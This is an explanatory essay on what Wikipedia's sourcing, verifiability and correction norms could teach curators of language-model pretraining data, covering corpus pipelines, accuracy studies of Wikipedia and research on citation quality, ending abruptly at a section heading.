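# What Wikipedia's editorial norms can teach the curation of pretraining data

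## What do Wikipedia editors and pretraining data curators do?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. Since it began in 2001, it has grown to more than 300 language editions, and its editors have developed rules about sources, tools for removing bad edits and procedures for settling disagreements. Pretraining data curators, whose field is much younger, select and prepare the text from which large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn language and facts. They work at AI companies, universities and non-profit institutes, and choose among billions of web documents.

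Wikipedia editors and data curators both have to decide which text to rely on, and neither can verify every statement. Editors argue in public about single sentences, while curators mostly write programs that sort millions of documents. Whether the editors' norms could help curators depends on how each process works, including what a model does with the text it gets.

### How a model learns from text

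Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers; given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares this forecast with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, the loss:

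loss = −log p(next token | preceding text)

If a model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and if it gave the token 0.99, the loss is 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the model's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

A model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. It can better predict the end of "The Eiffel Tower opened in" if its numbers somehow encode 1889. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence writes in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on its six open models, that pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge. But the training formula doesn't refer to truth, so if a page gives the year as 1899, training raises the probability of 1899 in the same way.

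The K2 Team argues against worrying too much about this. It treats a document as a set of labelled examples, in which each token is the label for the text before it, so "2+2=5" contains one wrong label and several right ones. For this reason, the team left most of its synthetic text (about 10 trillion tokens in all, written by other models) unchecked. The argument is reasonable for mathematics and code, since a solution with a wrong answer can still contain thousands of tokens of valid steps. It is weaker for isolated facts. The one wrong token in the sentence about the tower is the fact itself, and if few other pages mention it, there may be little correct text to outweigh the error.

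### One web page on its way into a corpus

A corpus is the collection of documents on which a model trains. One example is Dolma 3, the corpus for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on those models, gives counts for most steps in building the corpus. Suppose a hobbyist has put up a clear, well-written page on how engineers built the Eiffel Tower, but the page gives the wrong opening year, 1899.

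The hobbyist's page first has to appear in a crawl. Common Crawl, a US non-profit, copies large parts of the web and publishes the copies. The Olmo team started from 104 of those copies, with a cut-off at the end of 2024. A program then extracted the readable text from each page's code and discarded the layout.

Filtering means deciding which documents enter the corpus. The team's first round used simple rules to remove pages that came from blocklisted spam and adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or internal repetition, or were not in English. These rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and the page on the tower easily passes them.

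Next, the team deduplicated the collection by deleting exact copies (67% of what remained), then near-identical pages, then long passages that recurred across documents. This left 9.7 billion documents. From each cluster of near-identical pages, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date. So if the hobbyist had corrected the year in 2022, and the crawler had come back, the corrected page could have replaced the faulty one, but only because it was newer. No step compares the years given on the two pages. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's earlier report, gives another reason to deduplicate, which is that once every document is unique, any repetition in training is deliberate.

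Annotation means adding information to a document, such as its source or a reliability label, for the model or the curator to use. The Olmo team ran two small models over the whole pool. One assigned each page to one of 24 topics. The other was a quality classifier, which scores documents so that curators can drop the low scorers. Its examples of good text came from chatbot conversations and from answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A clearly written page about the tower might well score high, but its score wouldn't necessarily reflect its reliability, meaning how likely its factual claims are to be true.

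Curators normally keep labels of this kind in their own files, but they can also add information to the text that the model reads. The K2 Team appended one to five questions, such as how many times the letter "g" occurs, to its best web documents, along with answers that a program computed. Adding information to documents on a very large scale is therefore already routine engineering, but these additions concern the wording of a page, not whether its claims are true.

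Weighting means deciding how often a document or source appears in training, or how much it counts in the loss. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixtures of sources and topics, scored them on standard tests, and used the results to predict the best mixture. That mixture had a much larger share of science and software than the web does. The team also repeated high-scoring pages within each topic. In its example, it discards the bottom 40% and repeats the top 5% seven times. If the page on the tower is classified under science and technology and scores in the top 5%, the model could be trained on the wrong year seven times.

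All three operations fit into one expression, with w(d) for the weight of document d:

total loss = sum over all documents of w(d) × loss(d)

Filtering out a document d sets w(d) to zero. Repeating it seven times sets w(d) to roughly seven; the figure is approximate because repeated text gradually stops helping. *Manacá-1B* (2026), the report on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, reports that repetition is nearly as good as fresh text for up to about four passes. Annotation either changes the text of d or provides grounds for choosing w(d).

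A program draws documents at random to match the chosen weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the report on a small model with a fully auditable training run, explains that the chance of drawing from a source is proportional to its intended share of tokens divided by the average length of its documents. If an encyclopedia and a library of books are to supply equal shares, and the average book is fifty times as long as the average article, the program must draw articles fifty times as often as books. The OPEN-1B developers did no quality filtering and relied on that of the public datasets they combined, so one team's judgement of a page can affect another team's model without being checked again. Curators do read some of their data. The K2 Team built a tool that displays random documents and counted this kind of inspection among its most valuable practices.

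### How Wikipedia works

A reader who finds the year 1899 in Wikipedia's article on the Eiffel Tower can change it and publish the edit immediately. Most language editions don't require an account, although the Portuguese one does (Johnson and Lescak, 2022, *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*). The software stores every version of the article with the time, an identifier for the editor and, ideally, a short summary of what the edit did and why. Anyone can compare two versions. A revert is an edit that undoes an earlier one. Each article also has a talk page, where editors discuss what it should say.

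Most Wikipedia edits need no approval beforehand. On the English edition, an automatic filter stops some bad edits before publication, bots undo others, and machine-learning models flag suspicious changes for human patrollers. Administrators are experienced volunteers who can delete pages, lock them against editing and block users, but they have no special say over what an article claims.

Three core content policies guide Wikipedia's text, and *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) summarises them for AI researchers. Verifiability requires that readers be able to check material against a published reliable source. "No original research" forbids editors to draw conclusions that go beyond those sources. Neutral point of view requires a fair representation of the significant viewpoints on a subject. All language editions share these policies but differ over which sources count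 as reliable. The English edition's perennial sources list records the community's verdict on sources that editors have repeatedly discussed. An editor who changes 1899 to 1889 therefore has to cite a source that other editors accept and that supports the sentence, but is not expected to prove the date.

### What a corpus keeps of Wikipedia

Wikipedia text reaches models through web crawls, which contain its pages, and usually also through a dedicated copy that curators add. They take this copy from one of the snapshots of the site that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes regularly. When the K2 Team found the same text in both places, it kept the dedicated copy.

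These snapshots hold articles in wikitext, the site's markup language, so curators delete pages without content and strip out the markup. This also removes much of the editorial information. Some conversion tools discard templates, the shared blocks of text that the software inserts into many articles. This can remove facts in information boxes and editors' warnings that a passage lacks a source. Johnson and Lescak describe one multilingual pipeline, by Guo and colleagues (2020), that removed reference sections, tables and lists. Curators seldom include talk pages, and Johnson and colleagues found only one-off datasets of them. The revision history is missing because the usual copy contains only the current version of each article. Curators also do not normally use the grades that editors give to articles. Johnson and Lescak found that almost all training datasets included every article regardless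 of quality.

All of this loss is avoidable. *MegaWika 2* (2025) describes a collection that keeps each citation's position in the article and, where the download succeeded, the text of the cited source. Clayoquot and Bayer discuss two more exceptions in *Wikipedia's political bias; "Ethical" LLMs accede to copyright owners' demands*. Common Corpus starts from the finished web pages, so it retains what templates insert. The Common Pile started from snapshots that included talk pages.

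How much Wikipedia a model gets varies widely. It supplied more than half the training text of BERT, an influential language model from 2018. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04% of the pretraining mix, or 2.5 billion tokens out of 5.9 trillion. That is less than one full pass through the available articles, in a corpus that repeats its favourite web pages up to seven times. (The figure leaves out any Wikipedia pages that came in with the crawl.)

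Elsewhere, curators repeat Wikipedia more than ordinary web text, especially when the corpus is small or training is near its end. The Common Pile, which contains only public-domain and openly licensed text, repeats Wikimedia sites six times, raising them from 3.1% of the data to 8.6% of training. Portuguese Wikipedia makes up 3.1% of the modest corpus behind *Manacá-1B*. The developers of *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) gave Wikipedia extra weight only in a later stage that trains the model on longer texts. Many developers now finish with a shorter stage on more selective data, often called midtraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, lists Wikipedia and Wikibooks as included four times in the largest midtraining mix, where they make up 4.9% of the total. For Olmo 3, the team had another model write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and these make up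 3% of the midtraining data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes Wikipedia among 19 categories of data and switches to a mix that favours quality for roughly the last quarter of pretraining.

Curators can give Wikipedia a high weight without measuring its accuracy. The Common Pile's developers set their weights by training a separate model on each large source and seeing how well it performed. They gave the top weight to Wikipedia and eighteen other sources, including the chat logs of a technical support channel.

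### Correcting an error afterwards

Dolma 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023 and is 21 months older than the newest web pages in the corpus. Suppose a vandal had changed the Eiffel Tower's opening year from 1889 to 1899 just before the snapshot, and an editor had reverted the change ten minutes later. Wikipedia's readers would have seen the correct year ever since, but the model would have learned from a copy that still contained 1899.

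The central difference between the two processes is that editors revise text continually, while a trained model keeps what it learned from a snapshot. Curators can fix a document in their next corpus, but this does not change existing models, and repeating the training takes a lot of computation. Developing the base model took over 90% of the computation for *Olmo 3*. Further training can change a model's answers, and a chatbot with a search tool can look up the current article. Neither is the same as reverting an edit, because the effect of one sentence is spread across the model's parameters and there is no stored earlier version that lacks only that sentence.

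| | Wikipedia | Pretraining data curation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | One edit, often a single sentence and its source | A whole document, or a whole topic or source |
| Time of judgement | Mostly after publication, and again whenever someone looks | Before training, for each new corpus |
| Who judges | Volunteers, with help from bots and filters | A development team, through rules, classifiers and test scores |
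| Can an error be corrected later? | Yes, by almost anyone who notices it | In the next corpus, yes; in the trained model, only indirectly |

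## How accurate is Wikipedia?

Wikipedia's editorial norms are worth copying only if they produce fairly accurate text. Researchers have tested Wikipedia's accuracy by asking experts to review selected articles, by comparing articles with textbooks and, more recently, by using software to search the whole English edition for statements that contradict each other. Their results range from 99.7% accuracy for drug information to incorrect information in nine out of ten articles on common medical conditions. Much of this variation exists because the researchers counted different things.

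### The comparison with Britannica

In the best-known test, from December 2005, the science journal Nature compared Wikipedia with Encyclopaedia Britannica. Its news staff chose scientific topics in advance, took the entries on each topic from both websites and sent 50 pairs to experts, who did not know which entry came from which encyclopedia. The experts looked for factual errors, misleading statements and critical omissions. From the 42 usable reviews, the staff counted 162 inaccuracies in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. Each encyclopedia had only four serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. The worst entry was Wikipedia's on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, in which a historian of science found 19 errors, compared with 8 in Britannica's.

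Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded a retraction from Nature, objecting that some reviewers had seen only part of an article. The reviewer on lipids, for example, received a 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article, and Nature then counted omissions. For the aldol reaction in organic chemistry, Nature's staff had joined passages from two articles with words of their own. They had also accepted the reviewers' claims unchecked, including a mistaken correction to Britannica's spelling of Crotone, an Italian town. Even on Nature's figures, Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies than Britannica, which the company did not consider close.

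Nature (2006) refused to retract the comparison. Its staff had shortened entries from both encyclopedias to make their lengths comparable. Because the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia an entry came from, their mistakes should have affected both error counts alike. In a longer reply, Nature conceded that the combined text on the aldol reaction may have confused its reviewer, but pointed out that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 inaccuracies.

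Nature's argument about blinding holds for the reviewers' mistakes. Even if half of all the reported inaccuracies were spurious, Wikipedia would still have about a third more than Britannica. But blinding can't correct for how the staff edited the texts before review. If they cut Britannica's articles more heavily, the reviewers would have reported too many omissions there, and Britannica's true lead would be larger. The comparison therefore suggests that in 2005 Wikipedia's science entries were somewhat, but not drastically, less accurate than Britannica's.

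Nature's comparison doesn't give an error rate, because Nature did not count the claims in each entry. Four inaccuracies would be 8% of an entry with 50 claims but 2% of one with 200. Some of the four would also be omissions, which matter less to a data curator because a model doesn't learn anything false from a missing sentence. A blog post, *Nature’s Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, reports that topics with many errors in one encyclopedia tended to have many in the other (a correlation of 0.574). Some subjects may be harder to write about, or some reviewers may be stricter. The difference between the two encyclopedias is therefore more informative than either total.

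### Drugs and diseases

In *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014) used textbooks to check individual statements. They randomly selected 100 drugs from a list of 300 that medical students in Munich have to know. From two standard German textbooks, they extracted what each drug is for, how it works, how the body processes it, its side effects and when doctors should not prescribe it. They kept only the statements that appeared in both books and looked for these in the German Wikipedia.

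German Wikipedia's articles on drugs contained 83.8% of the textbook statements checked, and their information was 99.7% accurate. In a similar comparison with English-language textbooks, covering 50 drugs, the English Wikipedia was about as accurate and contained 93.1% of the statements. The German edition's largest gaps were in its coverage of how the body processes a drug, where a third of the statements were missing.

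The 99.7% figure applies to a favourable selection of facts. The researchers checked only the material on which the two German textbooks agreed, about 55% of the textbooks' content, and did not check what Wikipedia's articles added on, say, a drug's history or patents. Facts that both textbooks share are also the easiest for an editor to look up. The result therefore shows that Wikipedia is highly reliable on core medical knowledge, but not that every sentence in the same articles is as accurate.

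Hasty and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in the same year. They had physicians in training compare the assertions in Wikipedia's articles on the ten costliest medical conditions in the United States with peer-reviewed literature. Because the pages changed so often, the researchers had printed them on a single day in April 2012, according to eWeek's *Wikipedia Articles on Medical Conditions Riddled With Errors*. Scientific American reported that nine of the ten articles contained incorrect information and that only the one on concussion appeared accurate.

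This study also had weaknesses. In *Wikipedia vs Peer-Reviewed Medical Literature*, a letter to the journal, critics objected to the reviewers choosing which papers to compare Wikipedia with. In another letter with the same title, Chen pointed out that the researchers had not tested the accuracy of the peer-reviewed papers. A disagreement could therefore mean that Wikipedia was wrong, that the paper was wrong or that the reviewer had picked an unsuitable paper.

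Even at face value, though, the two results are compatible. If a share p of claims is wrong and an article makes n claims, and errors occur independently, then:

probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.3% of claims are wrong, an article with 300 claims has a 59% chance of containing at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 95%. Most articles in an encyclopedia can therefore contain errors even when almost all of its claims are correct. The error rate per claim is the more useful number for someone assembling training text.

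Literature reviews have not settled on a single figure for Wikipedia's accuracy. Smith (2020), in *Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts*, surveyed 89 publications on Wikipedia's health content, of which 47 assessed quality. These varied in both their methods and their findings on accuracy and completeness. Some compared Wikipedia with clinical tools for specialists, so large differences were to be expected. Smith concluded that no general verdict on the medical content is possible and that any evaluation is a snapshot of pages that keep changing. (Smith also writes that nobody has challenged Nature's comparison, but Britannica did.) Kräenbring and colleagues, however, found that most earlier studies of health topics had reported few errors but a lack of depth.

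### Contradictions across the English edition

Experts can review only a tiny part of Wikipedia, and they need something reliable to compare it with. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by comparing Wikipedia with itself. It defines a fact as inconsistent if any other information in the encyclopedia contradicts it.

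The CLAIRE system starts with an atomic fact, a short statement that someone can check on its own. One example, from the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer, is that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. A language model writes a search query, and a search program returns 15 passages, tables or information boxes from anywhere in Wikipedia. The model reads them, works out what is still missing and searches again, for up to ten steps. It can also request a note on how to tell apart people with similar names, or an explanation of a technical term. In the example, the article on Costa says he was born in February 1902, so he was 34. CLAIRE then outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a contradiction is, and a person makes the final decision.

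To estimate how common contradictions are, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23:

23 / 700 = 3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%

Across the whole edition, that would be between 38 million and 122 million facts. The researchers call this estimate a lower bound, because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the facts it did not flag.

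The 3.3% figure is a lower bound on contradictions, not on errors. If Wikipedia's article on the Eiffel Tower gave the opening year as 1889 and its article on Gustave Eiffel gave 1899, both facts would count as inconsistent, although only one is false. If ten articles had the right year and one had the wrong year, all eleven facts would count. But a false statement may contradict nothing if it occurs only once, or if editors have copied it from the same faulty source into several articles. The share of false facts could therefore be lower or higher than 3.3%.

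The researchers also collected 331 confirmed contradictions from articles that editors regard as especially important. More than half (54.7%) concerned numbers, and in 23% of all the contradictions the numbers differed by one, often in a date. Another 10.6% came from different definitions of the same term, so neither article is necessarily wrong.

Semnani and colleagues report more potential contradictions in history (17.7%) than in mathematics (5.6%). These percentages include unconfirmed flags, so they are not comparable with the 3.3%. If they come from the same 44 flagged facts, each topic has only a handful. The ranking is plausible, since history articles contain many dates, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

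Almost half of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample were false alarms. The system mixed up people with the same name, treated rounded figures as conflicts and compared facts from different periods. On a test set with many contradictions, it reached an AUROC of 75.1%. Given one contradictory fact and one consistent fact, it scored the contradictory one higher about three times out of four, compared with half for guessing. CLAIRE used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Today's much stronger models would probably do better, but not every newer model does. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a newer model built for step-by-step reasoning, lowered the AUROC on the validation data from 80.9% to 68.1%, largely because o3-mini's scores clustered near 0 and 1.

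The system already helps people find contradictions. In the same amount of time, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions with it than with ordinary search tools and chatbots, though the test used articles that the researchers knew contained several. A curator could run a similar search over training documents, at least in a limited collection. The search would show that two documents disagree, but someone would still have to decide which one to keep.

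Contradictions also get into the tests that developers use to evaluate models. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test built from Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia, so a model can lose points for relying on the correct article.

### Other language editions

Apart from the German drug articles, all of these results concern the English edition. Johnson and Lescak attribute the differences between language editions to local context, each community and its governance, and technology. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2026) examined every edition except the English one. Checking the text with native speakers of more than 300 languages was not feasible, so they applied filters normally used on raw web pages and measured how much of each edition was left.

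The filters ran in this order:

- **Wrong script.** The program deleted characters from writing systems that the language does not use. This removed 3.33% of all characters but very few whole articles. Most of the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, for example, was a copy of the English one. The filter can't catch English text in an edition that also uses the Latin alphabet.
- **Identical articles.** Removing exact copies cut 1% of articles overall but almost 60% of the Yorùbá edition, where many pages contained only the word for "Reference". In Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 pages on different municipalities had the same text.
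- **Near-identical articles.** A method called MinHash estimates the overlap between two texts, which is the number of text fragments they share divided by the number of distinct fragments in both together. The researchers discarded articles with an overlap above 0.85, and this affected 28.33% of all articles.

Together, the filters removed 29.36% of articles but only 11.68% of characters, because many of the discarded pages were short. Bots had written a large share of these pages, for instance by putting the names and populations of different regions into the same few sentences. The near-duplicate filter removed 80% of the 6.1 million articles in the Cebuano edition, which is written in a language of the Philippines. Earlier researchers had estimated that bots wrote 99% of that edition. The Swedish edition lost 47% of its 2.6 million articles, and bots had written an estimated 68% of it.

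Tatariya and colleagues then grouped the editions into four tiers by the percentages of articles and characters that survived. An edition's size poorly predicted its tier. Arabic was in Tier 2, Swedish and Vietnamese in Tier 3 and Cebuano in Tier 4, while 113 editions in languages with very little digital text reached Tier 1. A curator who ranks editions by article count would therefore put some of the most repetitive ones near the top.

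The tiers measure repetition and stray text, and they measure accuracy only indirectly, if at all. A bot-written page with the right census figure is accurate, even if the next thousand pages look the same. An edition in which a small group of editors promotes a false version of history could still be in Tier 1.

To test whether the discarded text was useful, the researchers trained small models on the full and filtered editions. They first trained separate models for 50 languages and tested how well each identified the topic of a text. For most languages, filtering changed the score by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cebuano's score improved by 12%. The score for Acehnese, an Indonesian language with only 13,000 articles, fell by 0.12 after filtering removed more than half of them. Removing the same amount of text at random hurt performance more on average, especially in the lower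 tiers, so the filters were removing the less useful pages.

Filtering helped more when the researchers adapted an existing multilingual model to new languages. All but one of the adapted models did better on a reading test with filtered text, and Acehnese scores on topic classification now improved. But when they trained a model on 100 languages from the start, the effects were small, and scores on a test of logical inference fell slightly for most languages. None of these tests measured whether a model had learned true facts. The results support removing repetitive pages from large editions and being more cautious with small ones, where even a formulaic article may be some of the only text available.

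### What error rate should a curator assume?

An error rate below 1% per claim is a reasonable assumption for core facts in English or German articles on established medicine. Other settled sciences may be similar, but Nature's error counts are too old and too coarse to confirm it. A sensible working range for a random claim in the English edition is 1% to 5%. This range is taken from the interval for contradictions, the only estimate here based on a random sample of the whole edition, and the true error rate could be higher or lower. Dates and quantities are probably less reliable than the average claim, particularly in historical articles.

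*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026) reports that publicly accessible cited sources fail to support about 30% of the claims examined in the main text of biographies. Many of those claims may still be true, so this figure is not an error rate.

Most other language editions have no comparable rate that a curator could assume. A curator can start by using the tiers to find editions full of template pages, but would need speakers of the language to check a sample of claims before giving an edition extra weight for reliability.

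These rates also aren't enough to decide how much more often to train a model on Wikipedia than on other text. That depends on how much more accurate Wikipedia is than the pages it would displace, and the researchers compared it with Britannica, textbooks and journal papers, not with ordinary websites. A 3% error rate would be a strong reason to favour Wikipedia over pages with a 15% error rate, but not over pages with a 2% error rate.

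A low error rate also doesn't show which editorial practice produced it. The German drug articles averaged 15 references, 263 edits and 143 editors, and they covered a subject with good textbooks. Their accuracy could come from the sourcing rules, the number of people who checked the text or how easy the facts were to look up. Because these conditions occurred together, a single accuracy score can't separate their effects.

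Wikipedia's language editions share the same core content policies, yet some consist mostly of template pages and others hardly contain any. Evidently, a written policy does not produce a good encyclopedia unless people apply it. To isolate the effect of a particular norm, researchers have to compare similar articles whose editors applied it differently, or follow the same articles before and after a change.

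## Do sourcing rules improve articles?

Wikipedia stores every version of an article, so researchers can compare citations before and after a rule change. They have measured how many statements have a citation, how often editors cite sources the community has rejected, and how quickly those citations are removed. Checking whether a cited source contains the claim is harder, and recent results on that are less reassuring.

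### What verifiability requires

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that a reliable source exist for each statement, but not that every sentence have a footnote. Editors must add an inline citation (a reference attached to a particular statement) for quotations, contentious statements about living people, and anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source has to state the information explicitly.

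The burden of proof lies with whoever adds or restores text. Suppose an article gives 1889 as the Eiffel Tower's opening year without a citation, and someone deletes the sentence because they believe the year is wrong. Anyone who restores it must cite a source. According to Wikipedia's verifiability challenges page, this applies even if the challenger is mistaken, but not if they are vandalizing the article or deleting text in bad faith. Once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, the burden shifts, and anyone who removes the sentence again must name a specific problem. Editors who don't want to delete a doubtful statement immediately can tag it "citation needed", or "failed verification" if the cited source doesn't contain it.

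Because the rule requires a source, not truth, editors can remove a true statement if nobody has found a source for it and keep a false one if a respected newspaper printed it.

A reliable source is independent of its subject and has a reputation for checking facts. Editors consider the work itself, its author, the publication and the publisher. They generally prefer peer-reviewed papers and university textbooks, but also accept reputable newspapers and books from respected publishers. The hobbyist's page on the Eiffel Tower would not qualify, because editors accept self-published work only from established experts, and even then not for claims about other living people. Wikipedia articles don't qualify either, because otherwise editors could use one unsupported article to justify another.

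Reliability also depends on the claim. The policy gives the example of a newspaper, which is not a reliable source for medical claims, however good it is on other subjects. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) notes that the English edition treats Twitter (now X) as generally unreliable but lets editors cite it for what people say about themselves. Surprising claims need several high-quality sources. A single rating for a whole publisher or web domain is therefore a shortcut that saves editors from repeating the same argument.

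### How a source gets a rating

The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, was the first source that the English edition's editors formally deprecated. They debated it on the public reliable sources noticeboard in a request for comment, a formal discussion open to uninvolved editors. Supporters of a ban pointed to poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabricated stories. Opponents argued that the paper was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. The discussion ended in February 2017 with a ban on most uses. Editors confirmed the ban in 2018, the year they set up the perennial sources list.

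Each entry on Wikipedia's perennial sources list gives the source's status, links to the discussions, the year of the latest one and a summary of the outcome. It also has a link for finding articles that cite the source. The statuses are:

| Category | What it means for editors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally use the source in its areas of expertise | The New York Times |
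| No consensus | They disagree, or the answer depends on the context | National Review |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, and never use it for claims about living people | Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | They have agreed on a general prohibition, with narrow exceptions | Daily Mail |
| Blacklisted | They cannot save a link to it, usually because someone has spammed Wikipedia with such links | The Points Guy |

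According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, the software rejects an edit that links to a blacklisted site, but an editor can still add a deprecated source. Some uses of deprecated sources are also acceptable, such as citing the Daily Mail for some statements about itself.

Some entries have several ratings. Wikipedia editors consider the technology site CNET generally reliable up to October 2020, when Red Ventures bought it. They reached no consensus on the following two years and rate it generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing AI-generated articles with many errors. Fox News has a lower rating for politics and science than for other topics. A curator who gave either outlet a single score would lose these distinctions.

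Editors warn at the top of Wikipedia's perennial sources list that it is not comprehensive and that consensus can change. A source's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that it is good or bad. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) gives the most recent count, 880 domains in October 2025.

### A decade of citations

In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) examined how the English edition's citations changed between 2010 and 2020. They collected about 27 million versions of 20,000 random articles and the 10,000 most-viewed ones, removed edits by bots, and calculated two scores for each remaining version.

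Reference need (RN) is the share of sentences that lack a citation among those that should have one:

RN = 1 − (cited sentences that need a citation / all sentences that need a citation)

A program called Citation Detective classifies sentences by whether they need a citation. It splits an article into sentences and runs each through a classifier, which uses the words in the sentence and the section title to produce a score between 0 and 1. A sentence that scores above 0.5 is classified as needing a citation. For example, the classifier flags a sentence about how many homes a storm damaged in Florida because it contains statistics.

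Reference risk (RR) measures how often an article relies on sources that editors have prohibited:

RR = risky citations / all citations

A citation is risky if its domain is deprecated or blacklisted. The list had 356 domains when the researchers copied it in September 2021, and 54 of them were deprecated or blacklisted.

Suppose an article has 20 sentences that need a citation and 13 of them have one. Its RN is 1 − 13/20 = 0.35. If the article has 40 citations in total and one is to the Daily Mail, its RR is 1/40 = 0.025. Lower is better for both scores.

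The share of sentences missing a needed citation (RN) fell by about 20 percentage points over the decade, in both random and popular articles. By the end, more than 60% of the sentences that needed a citation had one. The share of citations to risky sources (RR) stayed below 1% throughout and fell in the later years. Popular articles scored better on both measures. Mathematics and physics articles had few risky citations but many uncited sentences, perhaps because editors support statements with formulas instead. Biographies were well cited but had some of the highest shares of risky citations.

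The researchers also found that the share of articles citing at least one risky domain fell from 0.95% before 2018 to 0.17% in March 2022. For comparison, they used an outside list of 791 false, misleading, clickbait and satirical news sites compiled by the media scholar Melissa Zimdars. The share of articles citing at least one of those sites stayed at 0.65%.

Finally, they measured how long a risky citation survived before someone removed it. The median fell more than threefold, apparently from 146 days in the year before a source's classification to 45 days in the year after. At the 75th percentile, the lifespan fell by about two months.

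Editors' experience also mattered. Baigutanova and colleagues matched edits by experienced editors with newcomers' edits of similar size and topic, made to articles with similar earlier scores. In random articles, an experienced editor's edit lowered RN by 0.013 on average, while a newcomer's raised it by 0.016. Newcomers who had once worked on the same article on the same day as an experienced editor raised RN by 0.012 in later edits, compared with 0.025 for other newcomers. The results for RR were less stable. With one matching method, newcomers reduced RR in random articles more than experienced editors did, but with another, newcomers increased it.

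Wikipedia's maintenance records show that citations have become more common. SunloungerFrog (2026) reports in *Unreferenced articles backlog drive* that 314,663 articles, or 8.9% of the English edition, were tagged as having no sources in December 2010. By March 2026, the number had fallen to about 39,000, or 0.6%. The article on tile-based games had no source from its creation in March 2001 until March 2026. The tags seem to have been important to this decline because they gave volunteers a list of articles to work through. More than 150 people joined the drive in March 2026.

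### Did the list cause the improvement?

The simplest interpretation of these results is that editors rated bad sources and other editors then removed citations to them. The unchanged figure for Zimdars's list supports this to some extent, because citations to those 791 sites should also have declined if editors had become more careful about all dubious websites. Ratings could plausibly have this effect because an editor who deletes a citation to a deprecated source can point to the earlier verdict instead of arguing the case again, and the software blocks new links to blacklisted sites.

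But editors list a source because they already object to it, so they might have removed it even without the list. Some sources probably also drew attention because many articles cited them, so their citation counts had further to fall than those of sites few editors had noticed. The timing also raises doubts. Reference risk began to fall in random articles in 2018, when the list appeared, but it had been falling in the most-viewed articles since 2016.

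The lifespan figures have two further weaknesses. A lifespan runs from a citation's addition to its removal, so a citation that nobody has removed has no lifespan and cannot raise the median. The researchers also left the Daily Mail and The Sun, another British tabloid, out of the main analysis because editors had repeatedly argued over their status. The threefold drop therefore excludes these two papers, whose citations tended to survive for a long time.

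Other language editions offer a rough comparison, because a ban by English Wikipedia's editors doesn't apply there. In *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023) searched more than 300 editions for the domains on the English list. Among the 40 largest editions, the ratio of articles with risky citations to articles with reliable ones was unusually low in English and unusually high in Russian, Armenian, Chinese, French and Bulgarian. Editors in 181 languages still cited the Daily Mail.

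This pattern fits the idea that local decisions matter, but other communities may simply disagree with the English one. The online newspaper lenta.ru, which the English edition has blacklisted, is a common source in the Russian edition. Smaller communities also have less time for such work. In May 2023, the researchers counted 1,156 domains on the English list, 211 on the Chinese, 60 on the Russian and 51 on the Swedish. (The English figure is higher than the 880 of 2025, probably because the researchers counted differently. One entry can cover several domains.)

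Bad sources also spread between language editions. Among articles that cited a risky domain, 73% of the Uzbek ones and 58% of the Hebrew ones had started as translations. A source that English editors overlook can therefore end up in languages with fewer people to catch it.

The objections probably started the decline and the list accelerated it, but nobody can tell from these data how much of the threefold drop is due to the list. A better test would compare sources that editors narrowly voted to deprecate with sources for which a similar proposal narrowly failed. Even then, the rule could fail because editors replace a listed bad source with an unlisted one, and reference risk would not detect this.

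Rating publishers also does little when a good journal publishes a bad paper. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* covers an analysis of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted papers. Editors had added just over half of these before the retraction, when there was no reason to object. Those citations took a median of 3.68 years to correct. Someone has to notice each retraction separately.

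### Do the cited sources support the claims?

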